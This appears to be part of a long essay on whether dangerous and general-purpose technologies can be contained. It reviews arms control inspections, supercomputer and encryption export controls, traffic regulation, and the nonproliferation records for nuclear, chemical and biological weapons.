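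The main objection is that such a system might itself lead to disaster. It would give any despot who captured it the means to detect opposition before it could organize. A world government with the same powers would leave no rival country for dissidents to escape to. Bostrom acknowledges these dangers but says weighing them is beyond the scope of his paper. He also points out that the system would take time to build, so waiting until a threat appears might be too late. That may be true, but building it early would also bring the danger of tyranny sooner, perhaps to guard against an invention that nobody ever makes.

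The system would also have to be extraordinarily accurate. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon. At one in a million, a world of 8 billion would have 8,000 such people. He supposes that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even then, the system could wrongly identify at most one innocent person in 10,000.

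The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom himself says the case for surveillance depends on how probable the hypothesis is. Nobody knows that probability, but there is plenty of historical evidence that governments abuse their powers. Some of his narrower proposals are easier to accept, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories don't need their own machines. This would create a chokepoint where none exists, and would affect far fewer people than surveillance would.

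### Inspectors learn too much

A state can prove that it is complying with an arms control agreement by letting inspectors in, so *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the fear of cheating explains less of the difficulty than people suppose. The problem, as in 1946, is that inspections also show the other side where to attack.

In their model, one state may try to build a weapon in secret while another watches. In each period the secret work succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. Without inspections, an agreement can hold if

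δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

S is what the agreement is worth to the two states together, compared with its collapse. G is what the cheater would gain from the new weapon, compared with the punishment for cheating. The secret work costs k, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most the cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance that the other state finds out. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The faster a state could build the weapon and the more the weapon would change the balance of power, the more closely the other state has to watch.

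Inspections make cheating easier to detect. Coe and Vaynman show that if this were their only effect, two rival states could always find an agreement that both preferred to an arms race, however strong the temptation to cheat. But inspections may also improve the inspecting state's chances in a war, and beyond some level of openness that state would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to reveal cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected state, and for some weapons no level of openness meets both conditions.

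Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet he kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed to see his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. He had good reason to be afraid, because the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was still hiding something, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

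Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but could not agree on armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so ordinary spying was enough to check compliance. An aircraft factory could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have kept track of it. Britain refused inspections because they would have shown France that British military stores had fallen dangerously low, leaving France no reason to trust Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

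American and Soviet negotiators later found a way around the problem for medium-range missiles. The United States had first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized that it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The 1987 treaty instead relied on more limited inspections, with continuous access to a single missile factory in the Soviet Union. A sensor there could show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

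The rivalries in the three settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the theory explains a great deal if it is correct. But it is hard to test, because a government that simply does not want an agreement can also claim that inspections would endanger its security. The evidence on Iraq is the most convincing here because it includes recordings of private meetings at which Saddam and his officials discussed the danger.

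Other writers think the problem arises before verification. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that verification matters only once both sides are seriously open to a deal. Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) goes further and argues that China and Russia cannot reach a meaningful agreement with the United States because they want to overturn the present order. Coe and Vaynman would reply that even hostile states should prefer to get the result of an arms race without paying for one. But that requires both sides to expect roughly the same result, and a government that thinks it will win the race has little reason to settle.

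Better tools for watching other countries do not necessarily make a technology easier to contain. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and artificial intelligence can reveal more about whether a state is keeping an agreement, but also more of what an enemy would like to know.

### When the weapon looks like the product

The technology itself partly determines whether inspections are both necessary and safe. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that nearly all technology is dual-use to some degree, so this alone cannot explain why states manage to control some weapons and not others. They ask how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Other states need more intrusive inspections when the two versions look alike, and those inspections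 expose more secrets when the technology is widely used. They applied these two questions to 24 technologies, some of which changed over time, giving 29 cases.

| Military and civilian versions | Extent of use | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | States agreed limits on long-range missiles in the 1970s and on weapons in orbit in 1967 |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Many agreements, including on warships and aircraft, with restricted inspections or none |
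| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Some agreements, including on nuclear technology, with intrusive inspections or limited aims |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Almost no agreements; the group includes drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology |

A technology can become harder to control as it matures, as space technology did. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence was confident it could recognize a weapon in orbit. By the late 1970s both superpowers used satellites for many military and civilian purposes, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American space shuttle, which the United States regarded as a civilian vehicle. The Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to settle such questions would reveal too much.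 Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

Nuclear technology is also hard to judge from the outside, as the Board of Consultants explained in 1946. But Vaynman and Volpe point out that it has few uses and is usually kept separate from other activities, so an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials discussed inspections with the United States in 1967, they worried about industrial espionage against their nuclear industry but did not mention any wider military risk.

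The two studies differ on why the superpowers failed to freeze their missile forces in 1964 but agreed to limit them in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets had changed. In the early 1960s, military and space rockets used similar launch pads, but the superpowers later moved their missiles into underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed above ground. The better satellites and the changes in the rockets probably both helped. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, however, governments can sometimes make a technology easier to control by keeping its military and civilian forms visibly different.

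Their evidence has some weak points. The Biological Weapons Convention covers a technology that they place in the hardest group. They count it as support for their theory because states have no reliable way to verify it, but an exception explained this way adds little support. In several other cases, such as hypersonic vehicles, they accept that states had other reasons not to want limits. They also leave out technologies that are only components of weapons or support them, such as microprocessors and electricity, so their results apply to agreements on weapons and are much weaker evidence about whether anyone could contain the general-purpose technologies behind them.

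### Three weapons compared

The table applies these factors to the three classic weapons of mass destruction. The factors affect one another. For example, a chokepoint limits the number of capable actors, and restricting a chokepoint sacrifices more when the technology has high civilian value. Biological weapons look the hardest to contain in almost every row. But the table leaves out how much armies want each weapon, which, by Dafoe's argument, could matter as much as all the rest.

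| Factor | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of capable actors | Small: nine states have them, and no non-state group is known to have had one | Large: many states with a chemical industry, and some groups, such as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo | Potentially large: many laboratories handle pathogens, though making an effective weapon takes further skill |
| Chokepoint | Strong: plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Partial: some ingredients are specialized, but many have ordinary industrial uses | Weak: many pathogens occur in nature, though suppliers of made-to-order DNA offer some control |
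| Visibility | High for the plants that make the material, low for the final assembly of a bomb | Low for production, high for use in battle | Very low: the agents are microscopic and production needs little space |
| Civilian value | Significant but narrow, mainly electricity and medicine | Very high, across most industries | Very high, in medicine, farming and industry |
| Ease of copying | Low: knowledge spreads, but every bomb needs more scarce material | Moderate: the methods spread, but someone must manufacture each batch | High: living agents reproduce themselves |

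## Has a general-purpose technology ever been contained?

General-purpose technologies are harder to contain than the weapons Vaynman and Volpe compared, because a government that restricts one also restricts much of its own economy. John von Neumann's essay *Can We Survive Technology?* (*Fortune*, June 1955) makes perhaps the clearest early argument that prohibition must fail. Von Neumann was a mathematician who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb and the electronic computer, and he was then a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme.

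### Von Neumann runs out of room

Von Neumann argued that the earth's size limited how long expansion could absorb the strains caused by new technology. Since the eighteenth century, industry had supplied cheaper energy, better means of control and faster communication. He argued that people mainly used the extra speed to work over a larger area in the same time, rather than to finish the same tasks sooner, because human habits and reaction times set the pace of most activities. Firms, markets and states grew as a result. He called this expansion a "safety factor", but by the 1940s little room for it remained. A war could by then overwhelm any country in Europe except Russia, and he expected that every nation would soon be as exposed to modern weapons as Manhattan Island would have been to those of 1900.

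He thought the next technologies would make this worse because their effects would reach the whole planet. His most striking example was climate control. He said a thin layer of coloured matter spread over polar ice would melt it, for about the cost of building a railway system, and that measures in the Arctic might change the weather in temperate countries. Anyone who learned how to improve the climate would also learn how to use it as a weapon.

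Von Neumann called banning the worst technologies and keeping the rest a "pseudosolution". He argued that the sciences depend on one another so closely that, in the long run, stopping any one branch would mean ending all technical progress. Useful and harmful techniques are also so closely related that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Governments had tried to separate secret military science from open science, and each success lasted perhaps five years. A ban would have to last much longer, and it would need enforcement everywhere because whoever broke it would gain an advantage. But an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if countries had already settled their conflicts. He added that prohibition went against the spirit of the industrial age, and that people would accept it only after the disasters it was supposed to prevent.

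He would have preferred to abolish war, but doubted that people would stay afraid of it. That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", which would require patience, flexibility and intelligence. He thought it unreasonable to ask for a more detailed plan in advance.

### Does "intertwined" mean "uncontrollable"?

The argument is weaker for equipment than for knowledge. Nuclear power stations and bombs rely on the same physics, which makes research hard to stop, but a bomb also needs scarce material that governments can count and guard. Whether anyone can control a technology's products depends on what making them requires besides knowledge.

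Where useful and harmful techniques overlap, a ban on the harmful ones also takes away some of the benefits. That gives governments a reason not to want a ban, but it doesn't prevent them from imposing one. They can also forbid a harmful use without banning the technique. They did this in 1977 for weather control, von Neumann's example, with a convention that prohibits hostile modification of the environment but permits peaceful cloud seeding. The convention is only weak evidence that such bans work, though, because nobody has developed a useful weather weapon.

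In his remark about secrecy, he conceded that a few years' delay can matter in military affairs, which partly undermines his conclusion. If safety comes from a series of small decisions, adopting a restriction that works for five years could be one of them.

The point about enforcement is harder to answer, and resembles the problem that defeated the plans of 1946. But it depends on many countries being able to make the technology. If only a few can, they may be able to keep it from the others without a world government, as the United States and its allies tried to do with computers during the Cold War.

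### The supercomputer threshold

In 1949 the Western allies formed the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet Union and its satellites. Members kept a common list of restricted goods and could block one another's sales. As small computers became common, the allies concentrated on controlling large ones. Getler (1984), in *Allies Agree to Restrict Computer Sales to East Bloc*, reported that a new agreement tightened the rules on large machines but freed many desktop ones. According to Tech Monitor, CoCom halved its list of civilian technologies with military uses shortly before the Soviet Union broke up, which allowed members to sell minicomputers and workstations to the Soviets.

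Supercomputers remained under control. The United States and Japan, the two main producers, had agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, describes what followed. American officials measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and companies needed a licence to export machines above a threshold. In the table, the 1992 and 1994 figures are the official definition of a supercomputer, and the later ones are the levels above which sales to countries such as China and Russia needed a licence.

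| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The General Accounting Office audits the US government for Congress. Its report *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions to the threshold from 1993 to 2002, which together raised it nearly a thousandfold. Most came in the last two years of that period.

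In August 2000, the government set the export-control threshold for computers at 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). The fastest mass-market processor then reached between 3,000 and 4,000, but manufacturers expected to sell a computer with eight newer processors, rated at 26,000, early the next year. Officials set the threshold just above that rating because they reasoned that nobody could control a product that factories would soon make by the tens of thousands a month. The law also required the president to consider how a foreign army might use such machines, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that his report covered only 22 of 172 known military uses.

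The same audit also called the controls "ineffective" because engineers could link ordinary computers, which needed no licence, into a cluster that worked on one problem together. Clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. One computing centre in India, which was on an American list of buyers that might divert goods to weapons programmes, was advertising its own cluster design.

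Two years later GAO objected to the increase to 190,000, which seems inconsistent with its earlier statement that the controls were ineffective. The government had justified the increase by predicting that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO asked the companies and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a machine. Defense Department officials said they had relied on what the industry told them, and the Commerce Department had not done a formal study of its own. GAO also cited a Defense Department analysis that found a cluster could not match a single machine of the same nominal power.

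GAO's two audits conflict less than they appear to, because a country that couldn't buy a supercomputer could still get the computing power from a cluster, but with more labour and less reliability. Scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a manufacturer's software, operators had to schedule hundreds of separate problems by hand. The controls had once been tighter. In 1998, GAO's *Export Controls* concluded that countries such as China, Russia and India could not obtain machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restriction.

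A more basic weakness of a threshold that follows the market is that many military tasks need only a fixed amount of computing. The threshold can keep the newest machines from a rival, but machines below it eventually become powerful enough for those tasks. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a report that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By 2004 most new desktop computers reached between 6,000 and 12,000. The US Energy Department judged in a 2001 report that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers, and within a year the government had set the limit at nineteen times that level. Machines at or below the new limit could meet 98 per cent of the American military's needs.

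The controls therefore delayed access to the newest machines, which mattered most for tasks that always need the best computer available. Nobody seems to have measured how long the delay lasted. The National Academies' *Dual-Use Technologies and Export Control in the Post-Cold War Era* (1994) notes that leading-edge computing technologies reached the mainstream only a few years after their introduction, which is close to von Neumann's half a decade.

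### Encryption, or controlling what people can copy

Supercomputers are large machines that only a few companies make, but in the 1990s the US government also tried to control encryption software, which anyone could copy. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long number, can read it. It has a narrower range of uses than computing, but banks, shops and telephone networks were coming to depend on it. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and in practice companies could usually export only products with keys of 40 bits or fewer.

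Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that rate it would have found a 40-bit key in about three seconds, while a 128-bit key would have taken some 30 billion billion years. A programmer could make a cipher a thousand times harder to break by adding ten bits to the key, whereas a manufacturer that wanted a computer a thousand times faster had to wait years for better chips.

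In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users encryption that governments were not known to be able to break. Other people put it on the internet, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years over a possible breach of export rules, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover. Volunteers in Europe later scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version's code and rebuilt the program from them.

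The Clinton administration also tried to shape the technology instead of holding it back. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the authorities decrypt them. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release it to investigators with legal authority. The chip attached a block of data to each conversation to identify the key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that the checksum protecting this block had only 65,536 possible values. A user could try blocks at random until the chip accepted a false one, usually in under an hour, and then hold a conversation that investigators could not unlock. The scheme was voluntary, and foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone to which Washington held the key. Few people bought one, and the government abandoned the chip within a few years.

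The courts weakened the export rules without overturning them. When the engineer Philip Karn asked permission to export a cryptography textbook, the State Department said the book needed no permission but a disk containing its code did. A federal judge upheld that distinction in 1996. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued while a graduate student to be allowed to publish an encryption program, and in 1999 an appeals panel ruled two to one that the licensing system violated his freedom of speech. The full court set that ruling aside to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

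Under new rules in January 2000, companies could export retail encryption products of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. Litigation and trade were two reasons for the change. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, which was far better evidence of foreign supply than the government had when it raised the export threshold for computers.

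The controls did not stop anyone who was determined to use strong encryption, but most people use whatever comes with their software. For several years American companies supplied web browsers with 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad, so the rules probably slowed the adoption of strong encryption among ordinary users. They may also have helped American intelligence agencies, but the agencies have not published enough for outsiders to judge. The controls also left a lasting security flaw. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into accepting the deliberately weak keys of the 1990s.

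Governments still have some power over companies that provide encryption to millions of people. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering new users in Britain its strongest encryption for cloud storage, after the British government reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data. The order could not remove free encryption programs from people's computers.

### Cars stayed, and the rules changed how people drove

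Some governments tried to restrict or ban motor vehicles. In 1865 the British Parliament, concerned mainly with heavy steam engines, limited them to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. It lifted most of these restrictions in 1896. The small, mountainous Swiss canton of Graubünden banned cars from its roads from 1900 until 1925, when voters accepted them after rejecting them in several referendums. The ban had no effect on the spread of cars elsewhere.

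Elsewhere, governments allowed cars but regulated drivers. Britain introduced number plates and driving licences in 1903, compulsory insurance in 1930, and driving tests and a speed limit of 30 miles an hour in towns in 1935. About 7,300 people died on British roads in 1934, when there were some 2.4 million motor vehicles. About 1,750 died in 2019, when there were close to 40 million, so deaths per vehicle had fallen more than sixtyfold. Better roads, safer cars and better hospitals explain some of this, but particular rules also seem to have helped. Deaths fell from about 7,300 in 1967 to 6,800 in 1968, the first full year of roadside breath tests, even though traffic was growing.

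None of these rules made it easier to do without cars, and they did little about harms that lawmakers had not yet recognized, such as the lead in petrol. Driving is also unusually easy to regulate. It takes place in public, on roads that the state mostly owns, in heavy vehicles with number plates. Most of the people it injures live in the country that makes the rules, so Britain could introduce a driving test without considering whether France would do the same. Von Neumann's claim that bans would need worldwide enforcement does not apply to rules like this, because requiring people to drive carefully does not put a country at a military disadvantage.

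### Slowing the frontier and regulating the use

No government in these cases stopped the worldwide spread of a general-purpose technology. The American controls delayed some countries' access to the most powerful computers, and traffic law changed how people used cars that nearly everyone could buy. Suleyman uses "containment" for all of these aims, but they have different requirements. Stopping the spread of a technology requires control over every producer and every copy. Slowing the spread of its best version requires cooperation only from the producers of that version, as long as they remain few. Regulating a use requires someone who can see it and has authority over the user, and the number of producers hardly matters.

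Some writers think export controls achieved more than this. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* argues that CoCom "for all intents and purposes" worked, though officials at the time constantly complained that it did not. McLoughlin and Fergusson say CoCom's effect became clear when the Soviet bloc collapsed and outsiders saw how poor its technology was. If so, the allies held back a superpower's computing for four decades. But central planning also gave Soviet factories little reason to improve their products, and without a comparison case, we can't separate the two causes. Cappiello's thesis on the 1960s, *Minding the Gap* (2010), offers some evidence that the controls had an effect, arguing that changes in them produced corresponding changes in Soviet technology policy. Even if CoCom caused the whole lag, it held back only one group of countries while computers spread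 everywhere else.

Others thought that even slowing the frontier was no longer possible. In 2001 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called for an end to the computer controls because no measure could capture the power of linked machines. The State Department told GAO in 2002 that the government could no longer control powerful computers effectively. GAO replied that market conditions did not yet support this claim. The industry argued that controls could destroy the American lead, since companies used export profits to develop new machines. That is doubtful, at least for controls on sales to China, which bought about 3 per cent of American exports of computers and components in 2004.

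The distinction between controlling the frontier and controlling use is also hard to maintain when the user is in another country. Between 1996 and 2000 the United States tried to regulate use abroad by setting a lower threshold for military buyers than for civilian ones. China did not allow American officials to check where the computers had gone until 1998, and in early 2002 about 700 checks were still outstanding. The United States refused to approve computers for nuclear work in Russia, but the weapons laboratory at Sarov, where Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb, reportedly obtained 16 IBM machines. The United States asked for them back, and after two years of negotiation Russia agreed to move them to a new commercial computing centre in Sarov.

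## Which attempts at containment have worked, and how well?

Governments have contained weapons and single products better than computers or cars, but how well depends on the measure. Few states have nuclear weapons, but those states still own thousands of them. Governments have gassed and poisoned people since 2013, even though countries have destroyed the chemical arsenals they declared. We can compare the cases by asking how far the technology spread, whether people used it, and whether anyone who had it gave it up.

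### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

At a press conference in March 1963, John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also imagined a president in the 1970s facing "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with nuclear weapons (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). By 1975 six states had tested a bomb, and Israel probably had bombs too. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm peace institute's yearbook, lists nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

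The gap is large, but not all of it is due to control. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he said his forecast would come true "unless we are successful". In 1960 he had spoken of signs that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964, but only five had tested a bomb by then. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not open for signature until 1968, so it cannot explain that shortfall. Either fewer governments wanted the bomb than he supposed, or they found it harder to make.

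No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, which is a better record than almost anyone expected in 1946. Few countries have given up nuclear weapons. South Africa is the only one to have given up weapons it built itself, dismantling its six bombs around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union, which Moscow had largely continued to control.

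### Three physicists and no plutonium

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began testing how well secrecy protected the bomb. It asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design one from published sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb.

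The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified papers on the project, reports that the physicists could use Livermore's computers but not its secrets. The committee supervising them communicated only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer by their expression. The physicists rejected the simpler type of bomb that the United States had dropped on Hiroshima, partly because they found the plutonium type a more interesting problem. By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a design. James Frank, a senior weapons designer, later told them that it would have produced an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

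A handful of people could design the weapon, but making the plutonium required an industry. An appendix to the laboratory's report assumed a large reactor and plants for processing uranium and plutonium. These would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff. The plutonium would be the main expense of the weapon.

The experiment is weaker evidence than people often suppose. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, points out that censors removed almost everything that would show whether the design worked. The surviving parts of Livermore's review suggest that it might not have. The reviewers had better computer programs, disagreed with some of the physicists' figures, and thought the physicists were too confident about the size of the explosion. Frank's favourable verdict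 is a remark that Dobson recalled decades later. Wellerstein also notes that nobody had to produce the material, shape the parts or assemble a device.

The experiment shows that capable outsiders could make substantial progress towards a bomb without classified information, which is enough to make secrecy a poor main defence. It does not show that bombs are easy to make, because practical skill remained an obstacle. Frank told officials that understanding is much harder to transfer than blueprints. He also doubted that just any three physicists would have done as well as these, who ranked in the top quarter of American PhDs in their field.

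### How the controls divide the work

In *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (2019), Rosenthal and Stern say that acquiring plutonium or highly enriched uranium is the most important and most difficult step in making a weapon. The scarcity of these materials gives other controls time to work. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, which reprints parts of the book, includes their view that secrecy is a "waning" asset because countries industrialize and information spreads.

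Safeguards are the inspections and accounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. They are meant to give early warning, an idea that goes back to the plans of 1946. They failed to do so in Iraq, where Saddam Hussein's government ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s alongside the sites that inspectors visited. The agency learned the programme's full extent only after the 1991 war. Safeguards did give early warning in North Korea, where inspectors found discrepancies in the country's account of its plutonium in 1992, 14 years before its first nuclear test. But other governments found no response that they were willing to carry out and that stopped the programme.

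The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear powers and requires its other members to do without the bomb. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will work towards disarmament. Members may export nuclear material and specialized equipment only under safeguards, although smugglers and careless suppliers have bypassed these. Each country also gets reassurance that its neighbours are under the same obligation. The treaty's separate effect is hard to measure because the governments most willing to sign were those that did not want a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

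Alliances reduce countries' desire for nuclear weapons, which matters most where a country could easily build them. West Germany and Japan had the engineers and money to do so but could rely on American protection instead. A protector can also use its leverage to stop a weapons programme. The United States pressed South Korea to abandon one in the 1970s and made Taiwan close one in 1988. American protection now seems less certain to some countries that depend on it. SIPRI reports that several European states want nuclear arrangements with France and Britain to supplement those with the United States, and that President Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal in March 2026.

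Governments have also used force to stop nuclear weapons programmes. United Nations inspectors dismantled Iraq's programme after its defeat in 1991, and Israel bombed a reactor under construction in Syria in 2007. North Korea, one of the poorest countries in the world, built nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections and sanctions. The controls have worked best on governments that were undecided, and no single control would have been enough for every country.

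### The limits that lapsed in 2026

The NPT's members meet about every five years to review the treaty. In 2026 they met in New York for four weeks and on 22 May failed, for the third time in a row, to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the failure largely to a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under international safeguards. Negotiators had already weakened the text by removing a direct call for new American-Russian arms talks and any mention of North Korea's programme, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

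The treaty remains in force, and inspections do not depend on a final document. Similar failures to agree on one in 2015 and 2022 did not lead to a rush to build nuclear weapons. The dispute over Iran may do more harm than the lack of a document. A government deciding whether to admit inspectors will notice that safeguards did not protect Iran's sites from attack, but also that the agency's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations.

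Limits on existing arsenals are in a worse state. New START, a 2010 treaty, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It let each side carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) notes that the pandemic halted these inspections in 2020 and the war in Ukraine then disrupted them further. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no binding limits on their strategic weapons.

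Russia had offered to observe New START's main limits for another year. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Donald Trump at first called this a good idea but that his government never formally replied. A few days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. The United States wants a new treaty that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and also restrains China. China says the United States and Russia must cut their arsenals first.

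The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports a joint commitment to "strategic stability", and Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports a promise of talks on reducing nuclear risks. They announced no limits on nuclear weapons. Trump said at the summit, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them", and warhead counts support his point. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,187 in January 2026, but most of the recent decline comes from dismantling retired warheads. In the year to January 2026, the total fell by about 50 while the number available for use rose by roughly 130 to 9,745, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). SIPRI expects the total to start rising too.

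### Poison gas

Gas killed roughly 90,000 people in the First World War. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned its use in war but let countries keep it, and they built up large stocks.

In the Second World War, the main European armies did not use gas against one another on the battlefield. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that each side feared retaliation in kind, and that "no gas" was a rule simple enough for enemies to follow without negotiating. Germany and Britain also tried to spare civilians from bombing, but that limit was much less clear and soon failed. Governments showed no such restraint where victims could not retaliate. Japan used gas against China, and Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers.

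Unlike the protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans possession and has an inspectorate. Eight countries declared stocks totalling about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The original deadline for destroying them was 2007, but Russia didn't finish until 2017, and the United States destroyed the last declared munition, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. No other agreement has had inspectors confirm the destruction of an entire declared class of weapons on this scale.

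A country's declared stockpile may not include all its weapons. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but it kept some back. International investigators found its government responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 that killed about 90 people, and for dropping chlorine on Douma a year later. Chlorine is particularly hard to control because countries need it to purify water, so no one can ban the substance itself. In 2018 attackers poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok nerve agent, and a woman who later came across the discarded poison died. Britain blamed the Russian state, which had certified the destruction of its stocks the year before. Russia denied responsibility.

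The convention has therefore removed the large arsenals but not the ability to make small amounts. It probably got this far because generals did not greatly value chemical weapons. Wind can blow gas back on the army that releases it, and troops with masks and suits can survive it. A state with nuclear weapons or accurate missiles has better ways to threaten an enemy. The exceptions fit this explanation, since Syria used gas on unprotected towns, and the poisoners in England needed only a few drops.

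### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, without waiting for other countries to do the same. His advisers thought the weapons unreliable and unnecessary for a nuclear power, and they did not want to show poorer countries how to make them. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union, one of the convention's three sponsors, had a veto there.

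The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From the mid-1970s an organization called Biopreparat worked on weapons while posing as a civilian drug and vaccine business, and the programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, which killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some respected Western scientists believed them. Outsiders began to understand the scale of the programme only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

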